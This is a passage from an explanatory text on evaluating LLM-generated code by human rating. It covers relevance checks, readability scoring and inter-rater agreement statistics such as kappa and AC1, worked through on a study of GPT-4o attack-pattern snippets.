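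It is also unclear what the raters took "logical validity" to mean. The researchers had already tried to compile the snippets, and any two of the five JavaScript samples include at least six that failed. Yet three raters accepted all 60 snippets and the fourth rejected only four. The raters either didn't count compile errors against a snippet or didn't notice them. Ignoring these errors is sensible if raters are judging only whether the code illustrates the attack, but the instruction should tell them to do so.

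Like the entry on physical locks, "Physical Destruction of Devices" has nothing to do with software, but GPT-4o wrote code for it too. Shahzad and colleagues advise users to check the relevance of code for such entries themselves, but don't say whether the rated samples included any. If they did, at least three raters accepted code for an attack unrelated to software.

### Checking the raters with known answers

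If a rater rates all 180 code samples as relevant, either they all are or the rater would approve any sample. The evaluator can check by mixing in mismatched pairs, in which the code belongs to another specification, because a careful rater should reject them.

Evaluators can also use the results on mismatched pairs to correct the relevance score. Suppose a rater accepts 90 percent of the real pairs and half of the mismatched ones, and never rejects relevant code. The true relevance rate is then 80 percent, because the rater accepts all of the relevant snippets and half of the other 20 percent, which adds up to 90 percent. This correction needs more than a few mismatched pairs. A rater who rejects all of ten could still have a true acceptance rate as high as 28 percent, the upper limit of the Wilson interval. If the rater rejects all of 30, that limit falls to 11 percent.

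Code paired with a random wrong catalogue entry may be too easy for raters to spot. Code for guessing passwords, for example, clearly doesn't illustrate an attack on a database. Pairing code with a neighbouring entry, such as another way of inserting commands into a program's input, better tests whether raters notice the kind of error a model is likely to make, but someone has to confirm that the code doesn't fit both entries.

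In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini read the code of two software projects and write requirements that the code met, plus a control group of requirements that the code didn't appear to meet. Doctoral students then looked at excerpts of the code and marked each requirement as implemented or not. They marked 107 of the 114 ordinary requirements as implemented, but the paper's tables imply that they also marked 38 of the 41 controls as implemented. Korn and colleagues conclude that the model had failed to write unimplemented requirements. However, raters who approved too readily would have produced the same figures, and nobody can rule that out without knowing which requirements the code actually met.

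Including known good answers also helps identify raters who are too harsh. Evtikhiev and colleagues mixed the reference solutions in with the models' snippets and showed them all in random order.

### Other safeguards

Raters shouldn't know which model wrote a snippet, or whether a person did, since they may expect more from one source than another. Evtikhiev and colleagues hid this information. Raters should also see the code without the model's comments when they rate relevance. A comment that names the attack may persuade a rater that the code shows it, and GPT-4o's snippets contain many such comments. Raters can judge the comments and description separately afterwards.

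The raters also have to know the subject. Evtikhiev and colleagues' second set of snippets described cards from the video game Hearthstone in Python. Two of the four raters had played the game for at least three years, and the other two studied its rules through videos and manuals. All four saw a picture of each card beside the code. Shahzad and colleagues say their raters had strong coding expertise but don't mention security experience. A good programmer may see that a snippet is unsafe without knowing which of several similar attacks it illustrates.

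A pilot round on a few snippets exposes unclear instructions while they are still easy to change. For *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real conversations with coding agents, two raters revised their written rules until they agreed on every label for ten examples. When they later rated each conversation's success, they discussed any pair of scores more than 20 points apart. Korn and colleagues wrote rules for labelling badly worded requirements only after their raters had disagreed, and two of the researchers then had to settle the disputed labels.

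A pilot round won't remove every disagreement about intent. In *TerraProbe* (2026), three raters judged repairs to Terraform code, which sets up cloud services. They used written rules with examples and did a pilot round on ten cases. Each pair of raters then agreed on at least 85 percent of labels across 30 cases, and most disagreements were about whether a repair matched its intended purpose.

Raters also need a rule for vague specifications. When Wang and colleagues first tried to rate generated code, the instructions named the other functions that the code should use but didn't explain what those functions did. The models' answers were so hard to interpret that scoring them meaningfully was almost impossible. The researchers replaced the instructions with ones that named at most five such functions and briefly described each. When a specification can't be replaced, raters can use a third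 label, "cannot tell", and report its count separately. Forcing a yes or no would score the model on a fault in the specification.

### Rewriting the specification from the code

To help check relevance, a language model can read the code without the specification and describe what the code appears to be for. A person or another model then compares this description with the specification. Two pieces of English are easier to compare than English and code, and a requirement that the code does not implement should be missing from the description. For the function that ignores the opt-outs, the description might be: "Return the email addresses of customers who last ordered more than 90 days ago, longest absence first."

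Ponnusamy (2025), in *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements*, calls this reverse generation and turns the comparison into a number, the SBC score:

$$\text{SBC} = 0.7 \times \text{semantic similarity} + 0.1 \times \text{BLEU} + 0.2 \times \text{completeness}$$

Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two texts. BLEU measures how many words and short phrases they share. Completeness is the number of keywords that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. Ponnusamy tried the method with four open models on 90 requirements for web applications. For one requirement, a service that calculates the area of a circle, semantic similarity was 0.7811, BLEU was 0.1241 and completeness was 0.3. With weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the score was 0.5468 + 0.0124 + 0.06 = 0.6192.

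Ponnusamy describes rewritten requirements that score above 0.55 as high in quality, but didn't compare the scores with human ratings. In the circle example, the keywords missing from the new text included "r²", part of the formula for the area, so code with the wrong formula could have produced the same text and score. Small but important differences are easy to lose in an average. "Orders over £100" and "orders of £100 or more" use nearly the same words, as would the customer specification with and without its opt-outs.

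Comparing the texts one clause at a time avoids averaging over the whole text. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) does this in both directions to catch missing requirements and behaviour that nobody requested. It also warns that translating a text back doesn't always show whether the original translation was right.

The best evidence for the reverse method comes from formal specifications, which state in mathematical notation what a program must do. Software can prove that a program meets such a specification, but not that the specification matches what its author wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove the front element of a list. The formal version called for removing the last element instead, and the proof still succeeded. When one model described the formal version in English without seeing the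 request, a second model spotted the difference at once.

Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs in four formal languages. A third of the pairs contained harmless rewrites, so a model couldn't score well by treating anything unusual as wrong. The score was the average of the share of good pairs accepted and the share of bad pairs rejected. A model that saw both texts and answered yes or no scored between 80 and 84 percent, and between 83 and 89 percent when it also had a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. The reverse method, with the same list, scored between 88 and 93 percent.

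When the first model could see the request, the share of bad pairs that the method caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, presumably because the model's description repeated what the request had led it to expect. Human raters might make the same mistake, so it could help to have them write one sentence about what the code does before they read the specification.

The advantage depends on which model makes the comparison. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a variant of the method did no better than a single question with the same list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier test with DeepSeek-V3 in which the reverse method did worse than asking directly.

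Ordinary code is harder to describe accurately than a short formal statement, because models tend to describe what the code seems meant to do rather than what it does. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) tested this by making small changes to working programs. One function, `get_min`, returned the first item of a heap, a structure that keeps its smallest item first. They changed it to return the last item, but GPT-4 still wrote that it returned the smallest. The function's name probably made the mistake more likely. On 150 altered versions of 50 human-written programs, GPT-4's descriptions reflected the change 49 percent of the time and GPT-5.2's 85 percent. Some of the descriptions that missed the change were accurate but left out the relevant detail.

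Even a recent model missed about one change in seven, and these are the faults that make code look relevant when it isn't. Removing comments and replacing descriptive names with neutral ones should help, since the model then has to rely on what the code does.

Another version of the method avoids comparing English texts. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, had a model describe existing code, then write new code from its own description, and ran the original code's tests on the result. Across seven models, the success rate correlated at 0.96 with pass@1 on HumanEval. The success rate measures how well a model describes and writes code, but it doesn't show whether a particular program meets its specification, because the method treats the original code as correct. A failure could come from either the description or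 the new code, and a model could get a perfect score by copying the code into its description.

For attack patterns, a multiple-choice question would be simpler. An evaluator could remove the comments from a snippet and ask a rater or a model which of five similar catalogue entries it illustrates. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, so a much higher success rate would show that the code alone is enough to identify the attack.

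## Rating readability by hand

Code can be relevant to its specification and still be hard to read. A readability rating records how hard it seemed to one person.

### Readability, understandability and maintainability

Readability is how easily a person can take in the text of the code. Understandability is whether the reader grasps what the code does. Maintainability is how easily someone can change it without breaking anything.

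Code can be readable without being understandable. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of four lines of Java that fetch a cookie for a web address, log it and attach it to a request. The lines are short and the names are plain, but a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call that fetches the cookie might fail or return nothing.

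Code can also be easy to understand but hard to maintain. Suppose a program has a 20 percent tax rate typed into twelve functions. Each function may be clear, but changing the rate takes twelve edits, and the program will give wrong answers if the developer misses one.

A score from 1 to 5 mainly measures readability, because a rater can give one after a quick look. The score is only a guess about the other two qualities unless the rater also has to explain or change the code.

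### Perceived and actual understanding

Scoring snippets for readability goes back largely to *Learning a Metric for Code Readability* (Buse and Weimer, 2010). In that study, 120 students rated 100 Java snippets, taken from five open-source projects, on a scale from 1 ("less readable") to 5 ("more readable"). The snippets averaged 7.7 lines, and each contained three simple statements, such as assignments or function calls. Buse and Weimer kept them this short to remove context and complexity, so the scores are weak evidence of how hard a whole program is to follow.

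The students agreed moderately with one another. The correlation between one student's scores and the group average was typically 0.55, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no correlation. Snippets with long lines or many names per line tended to score low, but the average length of the names made almost no difference.

Scalabrino and colleagues tested whether readers who think they understand code really do. They showed 63 developers, mostly students, up to eight Java methods each from a set of 50. The developers said whether they understood each method, and those who said yes had to answer three questions about it. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro reused 440 of these evaluations in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025). Developers said they understood the method in 304 evaluations, but answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of those and got at most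 one right in 89.

Some of the questions may have been harder than anything the developers needed to know. Even so, people often overestimate how well they understand code, and a high readability score could reflect that overconfidence.

### Agreement about generated code

Developers who work together may agree fairly well on readability. In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) asked ten developers at the software company JetBrains, who had all worked on the same codebase, to rate the readability of 30 Java programs written by ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also rated 12 specific aspects of each program. Agreement was 0.81 on whether the code separated its functions logically, 0.67 on naming and 0.53 on whether it used familiar patterns.

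The group's earlier study, *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), had 390 programmers label 120 AI-generated snippets and found much less agreement among them. Sergeyuk and colleagues think the main reason is that those programmers came from many companies with different conventions. But the earlier study also had many missing ratings and used a different statistic, which could explain part of the difference.

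Individual raters can disagree sharply about the same code. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) points to a snippet in Buse and Weimer's data that some students scored 5 and others 1, so an average score of 3 would describe neither group's opinion. According to the paper, the likely explanation is that some raters liked how short the snippet was, while others disliked its missing indentation and uninformative names.

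Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, expect similar differences over generated code. They argue that beginners may want more comments, while experienced developers may prefer concise names and simpler logic. In their example, three users each ask for different improvements to the same code, and a fourth is still dissatisfied with the version that includes them all. The best raters are therefore people similar to those who will work with the code.

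### Choices that affect the score

An evaluator can ask raters to score each snippet or to give one score to a whole batch. Batch scores are quick to collect, but they hide the worst snippets, and a rater may base them on the few snippets they remember best.

Written anchors are useful for rating readability as well as relevance. Buse and Weimer left readability undefined to capture the students' own intuitions, and suggest that a list of factors might have produced more agreement. The raters in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (2022), who compared code written with and without GitHub's assistant Copilot, had more guidance. They got written instructions with examples of readable and unreadable code, chose from five named levels and had to justify each choice in writing.

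Sergeyuk and colleagues described both ends of every scale, such as "Code is flat and linear" and "Code is overly nested". This doesn't help if the descriptions are unclear. On a scale about "balance in the color blocks" on the screen, agreement was −0.03, and informal feedback suggested the developers hadn't understood it. Another scale ran from too little explanation to too much, so the best score was in the middle. Averaging it with the other scales would reward code for being overexplained or underexplained, depending on which end got the higher number.

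The order of the snippets can affect their scores too, because raters may get tired or stricter, or be kinder to a plain snippet that follows a messy one. Buse and Weimer showed everyone the snippets in the same order, so any such effects remain in their averages. They checked that the spread of scores stayed constant over the 100 snippets, but this wouldn't reveal a drift that affected all the students equally. Sergeyuk and colleagues gave the developers the programs in random order and let them take breaks during the task, which took between 40 minutes and 5 hours.

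A low readability score may reflect the rater's experience more than the quality of the code. Scalabrino and colleagues note that a method from an Android app may be clear to an Android developer but obscure to a Java developer who has never written an Android app. Evaluators comparing programming languages should therefore record how well each rater knows each language.

Comments can make code seem more readable than it is. For example, a rater could follow the comments in GPT-4o's attack-pattern snippets without reading the code closely. In Buse and Weimer's data, the number of comments predicted readability scores only about a third as well as the number of names per line. They suggest that comments make code easier to read, but that programmers mostly comment code that is hard to read, so the two effects offset each other. This may not apply to a model that comments everything.

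To measure how comments affect readability scores, an evaluator could remove the comments from a random half of the snippets, choosing a different half for each rater. Each snippet would then have scores with and without comments, and no rater would see the same code twice.

A score also needs a baseline. If raters score human-written code alongside the generated code, without being told which is which, evaluators can see whether a 4 is high for those raters. In *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (2024), developers rated tests on a scale from −2 to 2 and scored tests improved by language models about as well as tests written by developers.

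Finally, one rater is not enough to judge readability reliably. *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Miah and Zhu in which ChatGPT's solutions to 100 R programming tasks averaged 3.8 out of 5 across eight qualities, including readability. According to Szych and Schwerk, a single master's student gave all the scores, so it is unclear how much the average depends on that student's taste.

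### Comparing pairs of snippets

Raters can pick the more readable of two snippets instead of scoring each one, which removes the need for a shared scale. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* that comparison also suits the subject better, because one piece of code can be easier to understand than another, but how understandable it is has no natural numerical value.

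*Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects* (2025) used this approach with 45 students. Each of the 51 pairs contained an original method with a maintainability problem and a version that a language model had successfully fixed. The students imagined maintaining the project and chose the more readable version or said the two were equal. The order within each pair was random, and at least two students judged every pair.

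Ranking 30 snippets by comparing every pair takes 435 judgments. If two models have answered the same 30 tasks, each rater can compare them with only 30 judgments, one for each pair of answers to the same task.

However, a comparison doesn't show whether either snippet is good. A model could win all 30 comparisons with code that nobody would want to maintain, so it helps to include human-written code in the comparisons too.

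### Timing readers and testing their understanding

Evaluators can also measure what readers do instead of asking for their opinion, for example by having them predict the code's output for a given input. Consider the function that was supposed to average orders over £100 but wrongly included those of exactly £100. A careful reader will say that it returns 150 for orders of 100 and 200, while a reader who trusts the function's purpose instead of its code may say 200, even though both might give it 5 for readability.

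Arvan and colleagues tested which measures of code difficulty best match expert opinion. Five senior engineers ranked eight snippets by how hard they were to understand. Over three rounds, they saw anonymous summaries of one another's judgments and revised their own until the ranking was stable. Then 44 undergraduates worked on the same snippets, which gave 14 measures of difficulty. The time students took to answer questions about inputs and outputs matched the experts' ranking best. Ratings on a scale matched it only weakly. Measures based on questions about the form of the code, such as how many loops it has, had near-zero or negative correlations with the ranking.

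With only eight snippets, a correlation below roughly 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, so the exact order of the 14 measures is uncertain. The raters were also students, and professionals' ratings might have matched the experts better.

Evaluators who time readers' answers should also report the share that are correct. Readers who guess will be fast, which is a reason to average only the times for correct answers. But if only the two best readers out of ten answer correctly, and do so quickly, that average will make difficult code look easy.

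The most direct test of maintainability is to have people change the code, then check whether the result works and how long they took. Researchers rarely do this. Among studies of code comprehension up to March 2026, Arvan and colleagues counted 37 that asked readers questions about the code and 13 that asked them to rate how easy it was to understand. Only four had readers extend the code, and four had them fix a bug.

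### The readability scores in the attack-pattern study

Shahzad and colleagues report one score per rater for clarity and ease of understanding, for each language and dataset. Each rater's scores were the same for both datasets, so the table below shows them once.

| Rater | Java | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 4.25 | 4.75 | 4.25 |

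All four raters had a fairly good impression of the code. Their ratings don't show much more than that, because each one covers 30 snippets. Some of the snippets may have been unreadable, but it's impossible to tell which from the ratings.

Shahzad and colleagues don't say whether each number is a rounded average of 30 scores or a single impression of the batch. If it is a rounded average, two datasets that averaged 3.5 and 4.4 would both appear as 4. If it is a single impression, the raters may have repeated their first answer for the second dataset.

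Shahzad and colleagues conclude that Python was the most readable language. Its lead over JavaScript comes entirely from rater 2, and without that rater both languages average 4.67. Raters 3 and 4 gave all three languages the same score. The researchers suggest that differing familiarity with the languages could explain some of the differences. Rater 2 may know JavaScript less well.

They also take the narrow range of scores as evidence that the raters agreed strongly. But two raters could both average 4 for Java while disagreeing on every snippet, if one gave a 5 wherever the other gave a 3. Checking this would require all 720 individual scores, one from each rater for each of the 180 snippets. The raters were already labelling every snippet for relevance, so scoring each one for readability would have taken little extra time.

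### The developer survey by Szych and Schwerk

Szych and Schwerk collected more detailed opinions about larger pieces of code. Their questionnaire covered one of each model's three DNA programs. Developers agreed or disagreed with 14 statements, which fall into three groups.

| Group | What the statements cover |
|---|---|
| Structure of the code (6) | Helpful names, readable formatting, clear function inputs, correct type declarations, well-separated functions, no unnecessary complexity |
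| Comments and explanations (5) | Comments that are short enough, well placed, helpful, or apparently auto-generated and meaningless; a useful README file describing the project |
| Ease of use (3) | Functions that are easy to use, modify and test |

Agreeing with a statement is a favorable rating of the code, except for the statement that comments seem auto-generated and meaningless. Anyone who averages the answers has to reverse the scores for that statement first. The three statements about ease of use are about maintainability, but the developers didn't modify or test anything, so they were predicting how easy the work would be.

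The ten respondents were mostly experienced staff at large international companies. Nine had tried GPT-4.1, four had used Claude Opus 4 and three had used DeepSeek-V3.

GPT-4.1's program got the worst reviews. Respondents were most negative about its comments, and mostly negative or neutral about its naming, separation of functions, and ease of modification and testing. In a free-text box, they complained of a chaotic structure, missing documentation and settings written directly into the code.

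The respondents mostly agreed with the positive statements about the other two programs. They were largely neutral about the comments in Claude's program and about whether it was too complex. They disagreed sharply about the complexity of DeepSeek's program, and most were neutral on how easy it would be to read, modify or test. Some praised how easily they could change its settings.

Six of the ten respondents preferred to work with Claude's program, four preferred DeepSeek's, and none chose GPT-4.1's. If all three programs had been equally appealing, the chance of nobody choosing GPT-4.1's would have been only about 2 percent.

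The result applies only to those programs, though, and the choice of programs is puzzling. Szych and Schwerk say they picked the attempt from each model that passed the most tests and used code quality to break ties. But the Claude program they picked passed two tests, and another of Claude's passed three. The GPT-4.1 program they picked tied with another that ran without repairs and had half as many style faults. According to SonarQube, the one they picked would take 64 minutes to clean up, the longest of the nine. GPT-4.1 might have done better with its other program.

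Szych and Schwerk also don't mention hiding which model wrote each program. The sample was limited to people who use LinkedIn and like answering surveys. They suggest asking about only one model per survey, because a shorter form might attract more respondents. But different people would then judge each model, and a strict group could make one model look worse.

### Readability and test results in the COBOL study

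Entin and colleagues compared readability with correctness in their study of translating COBOL into C. Twelve computer science students rated the readability of ten programs from 1 to 5. Human-written C averaged 4.35, and translations by four language models, using the researchers' repair method, averaged 3.78 to 4.05. GnuCOBOL, which translates by fixed rules, averaged 1.34. It turned one simple program into 283 lines of C plus two supporting files, though a person would need only about 20 lines.

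GnuCOBOL's translations were the standard of correctness in the study but were almost unreadable, so code can be correct without being readable. Entin and colleagues grouped the language models' translations by the share of tests passed, in bands of 20 percentage points, and found no trend in readability. They conclude that readability is largely independent of correctness for translations by language models.

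This result seems to rest on scores from another language model, Grok Fast 1, which rated the whole set. It can't rest on the students' scores, because every language model's translation of the ten programs they rated passed more than 97 percent of its tests. On those ten programs, Grok gave the human-written code 3.40 and the models' translations between 4.00 and 4.30, but the students preferred the human-written code.

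The conclusion is still plausible, because many faults barely change how code looks. Character positions in a text start at 1 in COBOL and at 0 in C, so a translation from COBOL to C has to subtract 1 from each position. One translation left out the subtraction, which made it wrong but no harder to read. To test the conclusion properly, people would have to rate translations from every band without knowing how many tests each had passed.

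## Measuring whether the raters agree

A relevance or readability rating is of little use if another rater would have given a different one. Agreement statistics measure how often people who rate the same items separately give the same rating. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, cite a count of 39 such statistics for unordered labels alone, though only a handful are in wide use.

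### Percent agreement and chance

Percent agreement is the share of rater pairs that gave the same label to the same item, averaged over items. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement by chance. In an example from Lombard and colleagues, two raters each say "yes" to 90 of 100 items. They both say "yes" to 81 and both say "no" to 1, so they agree on 82 percent. But two people who said "yes" 90 percent of the time without looking at the items would also agree on 82 percent on average, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

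Chance-corrected statistics subtract this expected agreement. If Pₐ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, most of them have the form

$$\frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate Pₑ. In the table, p is the share of "yes" among all labels, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares for two individual raters.

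| Statistic | Raters | Pₑ for yes-or-no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | p² + (1 − p)² |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | 2p(1 − p) |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between two labels drawn at random from the whole set. It works with any number of raters, with scores as well as labels, and with missing ratings.

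### The Java labels step by step

Three of the four raters in the attack-pattern study accepted all 60 Java snippets, and the second rater rejected five. Shahzad and colleagues report only percent agreement, so the other figures below are calculated from their published table of label counts.

Four raters form six pairs. On 55 snippets, all six pairs agree. On each of the other five, the three pairs that include rater 2 disagree and the remaining three agree, so agreement is 50 percent. The average is (55 × 1 + 5 × 0.5)/60, or 95.8 percent.

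Of the 240 labels, 235 are "yes", so p is 0.979. For Fleiss' kappa, the agreement expected by chance is 0.979² + 0.021², or 95.9 percent. This is slightly more than the raters achieved, so kappa is just below zero:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9583 - 0.9592}{1 - 0.9592} \approx -0.02$$

For AC1, the agreement expected by chance is only 2 × 0.979 × 0.021, or 4.1 percent:

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.9583 - 0.0408}{1 - 0.0408} \approx 0.96$$

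Krippendorff's alpha is also about −0.02. Cohen's kappa is exactly 0 for each pair that includes rater 2. It is undefined for the other three pairs because both raters accepted everything, so their expected agreement is 100 percent and the formula divides by zero.

The same labels therefore show either almost perfect agreement or none beyond chance, depending on the measure. No two raters agreed on a rejection, and with only five "no" labels among 240, 95.8 percent is the lowest percent agreement possible. All of these figures would be the same if rater 2 had chosen the five snippets at random.

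The same calculation gives 96.7 percent for JavaScript, which matches the study. For Python, where rater 2 rejected six snippets, it gives (54 + 6 × 0.5)/60, or 95.0 percent, but the figure in the study's text is 93.33 percent. That figure would require eight rejections by a single rater, so either the table or the text is wrong. The discrepancy makes little difference, since Fleiss' kappa is slightly negative for both languages too.

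### The case for percent agreement

Shahzad and colleagues argue that percent agreement suits small samples in which nearly every label is "yes". They say that kappa and alpha penalise isolated disagreements too heavily and can drop sharply when there are few items. They cite Lombard and colleagues, among others, in support, but that paper calls percent agreement "an overly liberal index", although it also reports a general view that chance-corrected statistics are too conservative.

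The researchers are right that kappa is unstable here. If rater 1 had rejected just one of the five snippets that rater 2 rejected, Fleiss' kappa would have risen from −0.02 to 0.09. But percent agreement would have fallen from 95.8 to 95.6 percent, even though two raters would have rejected the same snippet.

The table extends this to cases where more raters reject the same five snippets. The last column shows how often a second rater also says "no" when one rater does.

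| Raters who reject the five snippets | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 95.8% | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0% |
| Two | 94.4% | 0.30 | 0.94 | 33% |
| Three | 95.8% | 0.64 | 0.95 | 67% |
| Four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

Percent agreement is the same whether one of the four raters rejects the snippets or three do, and AC1 barely changes. A single rater's rejections may be a personal quirk, but if three raters reject the snippets, the fourth has probably missed something. Kappa differs between the two cases, so it is more informative here, although a kappa based on five rejected snippets is very uncertain.

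### Kappa when one label is rare

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this problem in 1990. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) summarises the two paradoxes Feinstein and Cicchetti identified. The first is that kappa can be low even when the raters agree on most items, if one label is much more common than the other.

Second, kappa can be higher when the raters have opposite tendencies. Suppose one rater accepts 60 of 100 snippets, another accepts 70, and they agree on 60. Cohen's kappa is 0.13. If the second rater accepts only 30 and they still agree on 60, kappa rises to 0.26, because such raters would agree less often by chance.

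Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives an example of the first paradox. Two raters classify 125 people. They both rate 118 of them positive and disagree on the other 7. They agree on 94.4 percent of cases, but Scott's pi, the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa, is −0.03.

Suppose two raters each correctly label 95 percent of good snippets and 95 percent of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. They agree 90.5 percent of the time, regardless of how many snippets are bad. By Gwet's formula, their kappa is 0.81 if half of the snippets are bad, 0.61 if a tenth are, and 0.25 if 2 percent are. The raters are equally accurate in all three cases, so a low kappa on a lopsided sample doesn't prove that they are careless.

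Gwet designed AC1 to avoid this drop. He assumes that raters guess on only some of the items, and that when at least one of them guesses, they agree half the time. He can't observe how often they guess, so he estimates it from how evenly the labels are split, as 4p(1 − p). Chance agreement in AC1 is half of that, or 2p(1 − p). If nearly all the labels are "yes", the formula implies that the raters hardly ever guessed.

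This is a strong assumption for the attack-pattern study, because a rater who accepted every snippet without reading it would also produce only "yes" labels. Gwet's model also assumes that raters are always correct when they aren't guessing, so it doesn't account for confident mistakes.

Vach and Gerke (2023) point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two independent raters would disagree. That is why the 4.1 percent in the Java calculation equals 100 minus 95.9. In their example, two raters each accept 90 percent of the items and never reject the same one. They agree on 80 percent, the lowest agreement possible with those acceptance rates. Cohen's kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76.

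Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measures bias against a "true" agreement defined by his own model of guessing, so AC1 naturally comes closer to it than kappa does.

Verbal labels can make the choice of statistic look less important than it is. In a common set by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the boundaries were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. On this scale, agreement on the Java labels would be "almost perfect" by AC1 and "poor" by kappa. Vach and Gerke advise against applying these verbal labels to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa.

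*The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026) had a similar result to the attack-pattern study. Eight raters used a hospital checklist on 20 observations. Agreement on individual items ranged from 90 to 100 percent, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.006 to 1. One item had 97 percent agreement but a kappa of 0.027. The researchers inspected the items with lower agreement and traced most of the disagreement to one rater.

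### Testing whether raters can spot bad code

Choosing a different statistic can't fix a sample with almost no bad code in it. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a short guide to planning agreement studies, suggests balancing the positive and negative cases. For relevance ratings, the evaluator could do this by adding code paired with the wrong specification.

If the four raters judge 30 matching and 30 mismatched pairs, all reject every mismatched pair, and rater 2 also rejects five of the matching ones, percent agreement is 95.8 percent, as before, but Fleiss' kappa is 0.92. The five isolated disagreements now lower kappa only slightly because the raters have also agreed on 30 rejections. If raters 1, 3 and 4 instead accept everything while rater 2 rejects 25 of the mismatched pairs, percent agreement falls to 79 percent, which clearly shows a lack of consensus.

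The balanced sample measures how well the raters can tell good code from bad. Estimating how much of the model's code is relevant still requires a random sample of its real output, because the evaluator chose how many bad pairs to include in the balanced sample.

The evaluator should also report agreement separately for "yes" and "no", as Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed. To measure agreement on "no", the evaluator takes each "no" label and checks how many of the other raters also said "no". In the Java sample, the five "no" labels allow 15 such comparisons, and none match, so agreement on "no" is 0 percent. The 235 "yes" labels allow 705 comparisons, of which 690 match, so agreement on "yes" is 97.9 percent.

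These two numbers are easier to interpret than any single statistic, and they can be calculated from the individual labels alone. Papers should report the number of "no" labels beside them, because 0 out of 15 comparisons is weak evidence when all 15 come from one rater's five decisions.

The report should also give an agreement figure for each question and each language. Lombard and colleagues warn that an overall average can hide a question on which the raters hardly agreed.

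### Agreement on scores

Percent agreement and ordinary kappa treat two raters who give a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as two who give a 1 and a 5. For ordered scales, such as readability from 1 to 5, weighted kappa gives larger differences a larger penalty. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance. The penalty is often the squared difference, so one disagreement between 1 and 5 counts as much as 16 between 4 and 5.

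Suppose rater A gives four snippets 1, 2, 3 and 4, and rater B gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. They never give the same snippet the same score, so percent agreement is 0 and Cohen's kappa is −0.23. The average squared difference is 1, compared with 3.5 if the scores were paired at random, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. The ordinary correlation is 1, even though B scores every snippet one point higher. *Reliability and measurement error*, a textbook chapter, calls correlation useless for detecting systematic differences of this kind.

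The intraclass correlation, another option for scores, is here the share of the variance that lies between snippets. One version counts a rater's consistent strictness as disagreement and gives 0.77 for raters A and B. Another ignores it and gives 1, so a study should state which version it used. Ignoring strictness is reasonable if the scores will only rank snippets, but not if a snippet needs a score of 4 to be accepted.

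The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the snippets differ in readability. If the variance due to raters and noise is 0.3 and the variance between snippets is 0.9, the correlation is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. If the same raters score snippets that are all about equally readable, with a variance of only 0.1, it falls to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Raters can therefore look unreliable when a model's code is consistently tidy.

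Weighted kappa also needs enough snippets for a valid significance test. Using simulations, Cicchetti and Fleiss found in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa* that the minimum is between 20 and 100, depending on the number of points on the scale.

Recent studies of code rating show that agreement depends on the task. The overall scores from Wang and colleagues' two raters had a correlation of 0.80 for newly generated code, 0.86 for translated code and 0.74 for summaries of code. Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used. For generated code, two measures based only on how each rater ranked the responses gave 0.75 and 0.63.

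The ten JetBrains developers who rated readability had an intraclass correlation of 0.78, but that isn't directly comparable with a correlation between two raters. Percent agreement is also hard to compare across studies. The raters in *TerraProbe* agreed on at least 85 percent of labels, compared with 95.8 percent in the attack-pattern study, but the lower figure could still reflect better judgment if the *TerraProbe* labels were more evenly divided.

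### How many raters to use

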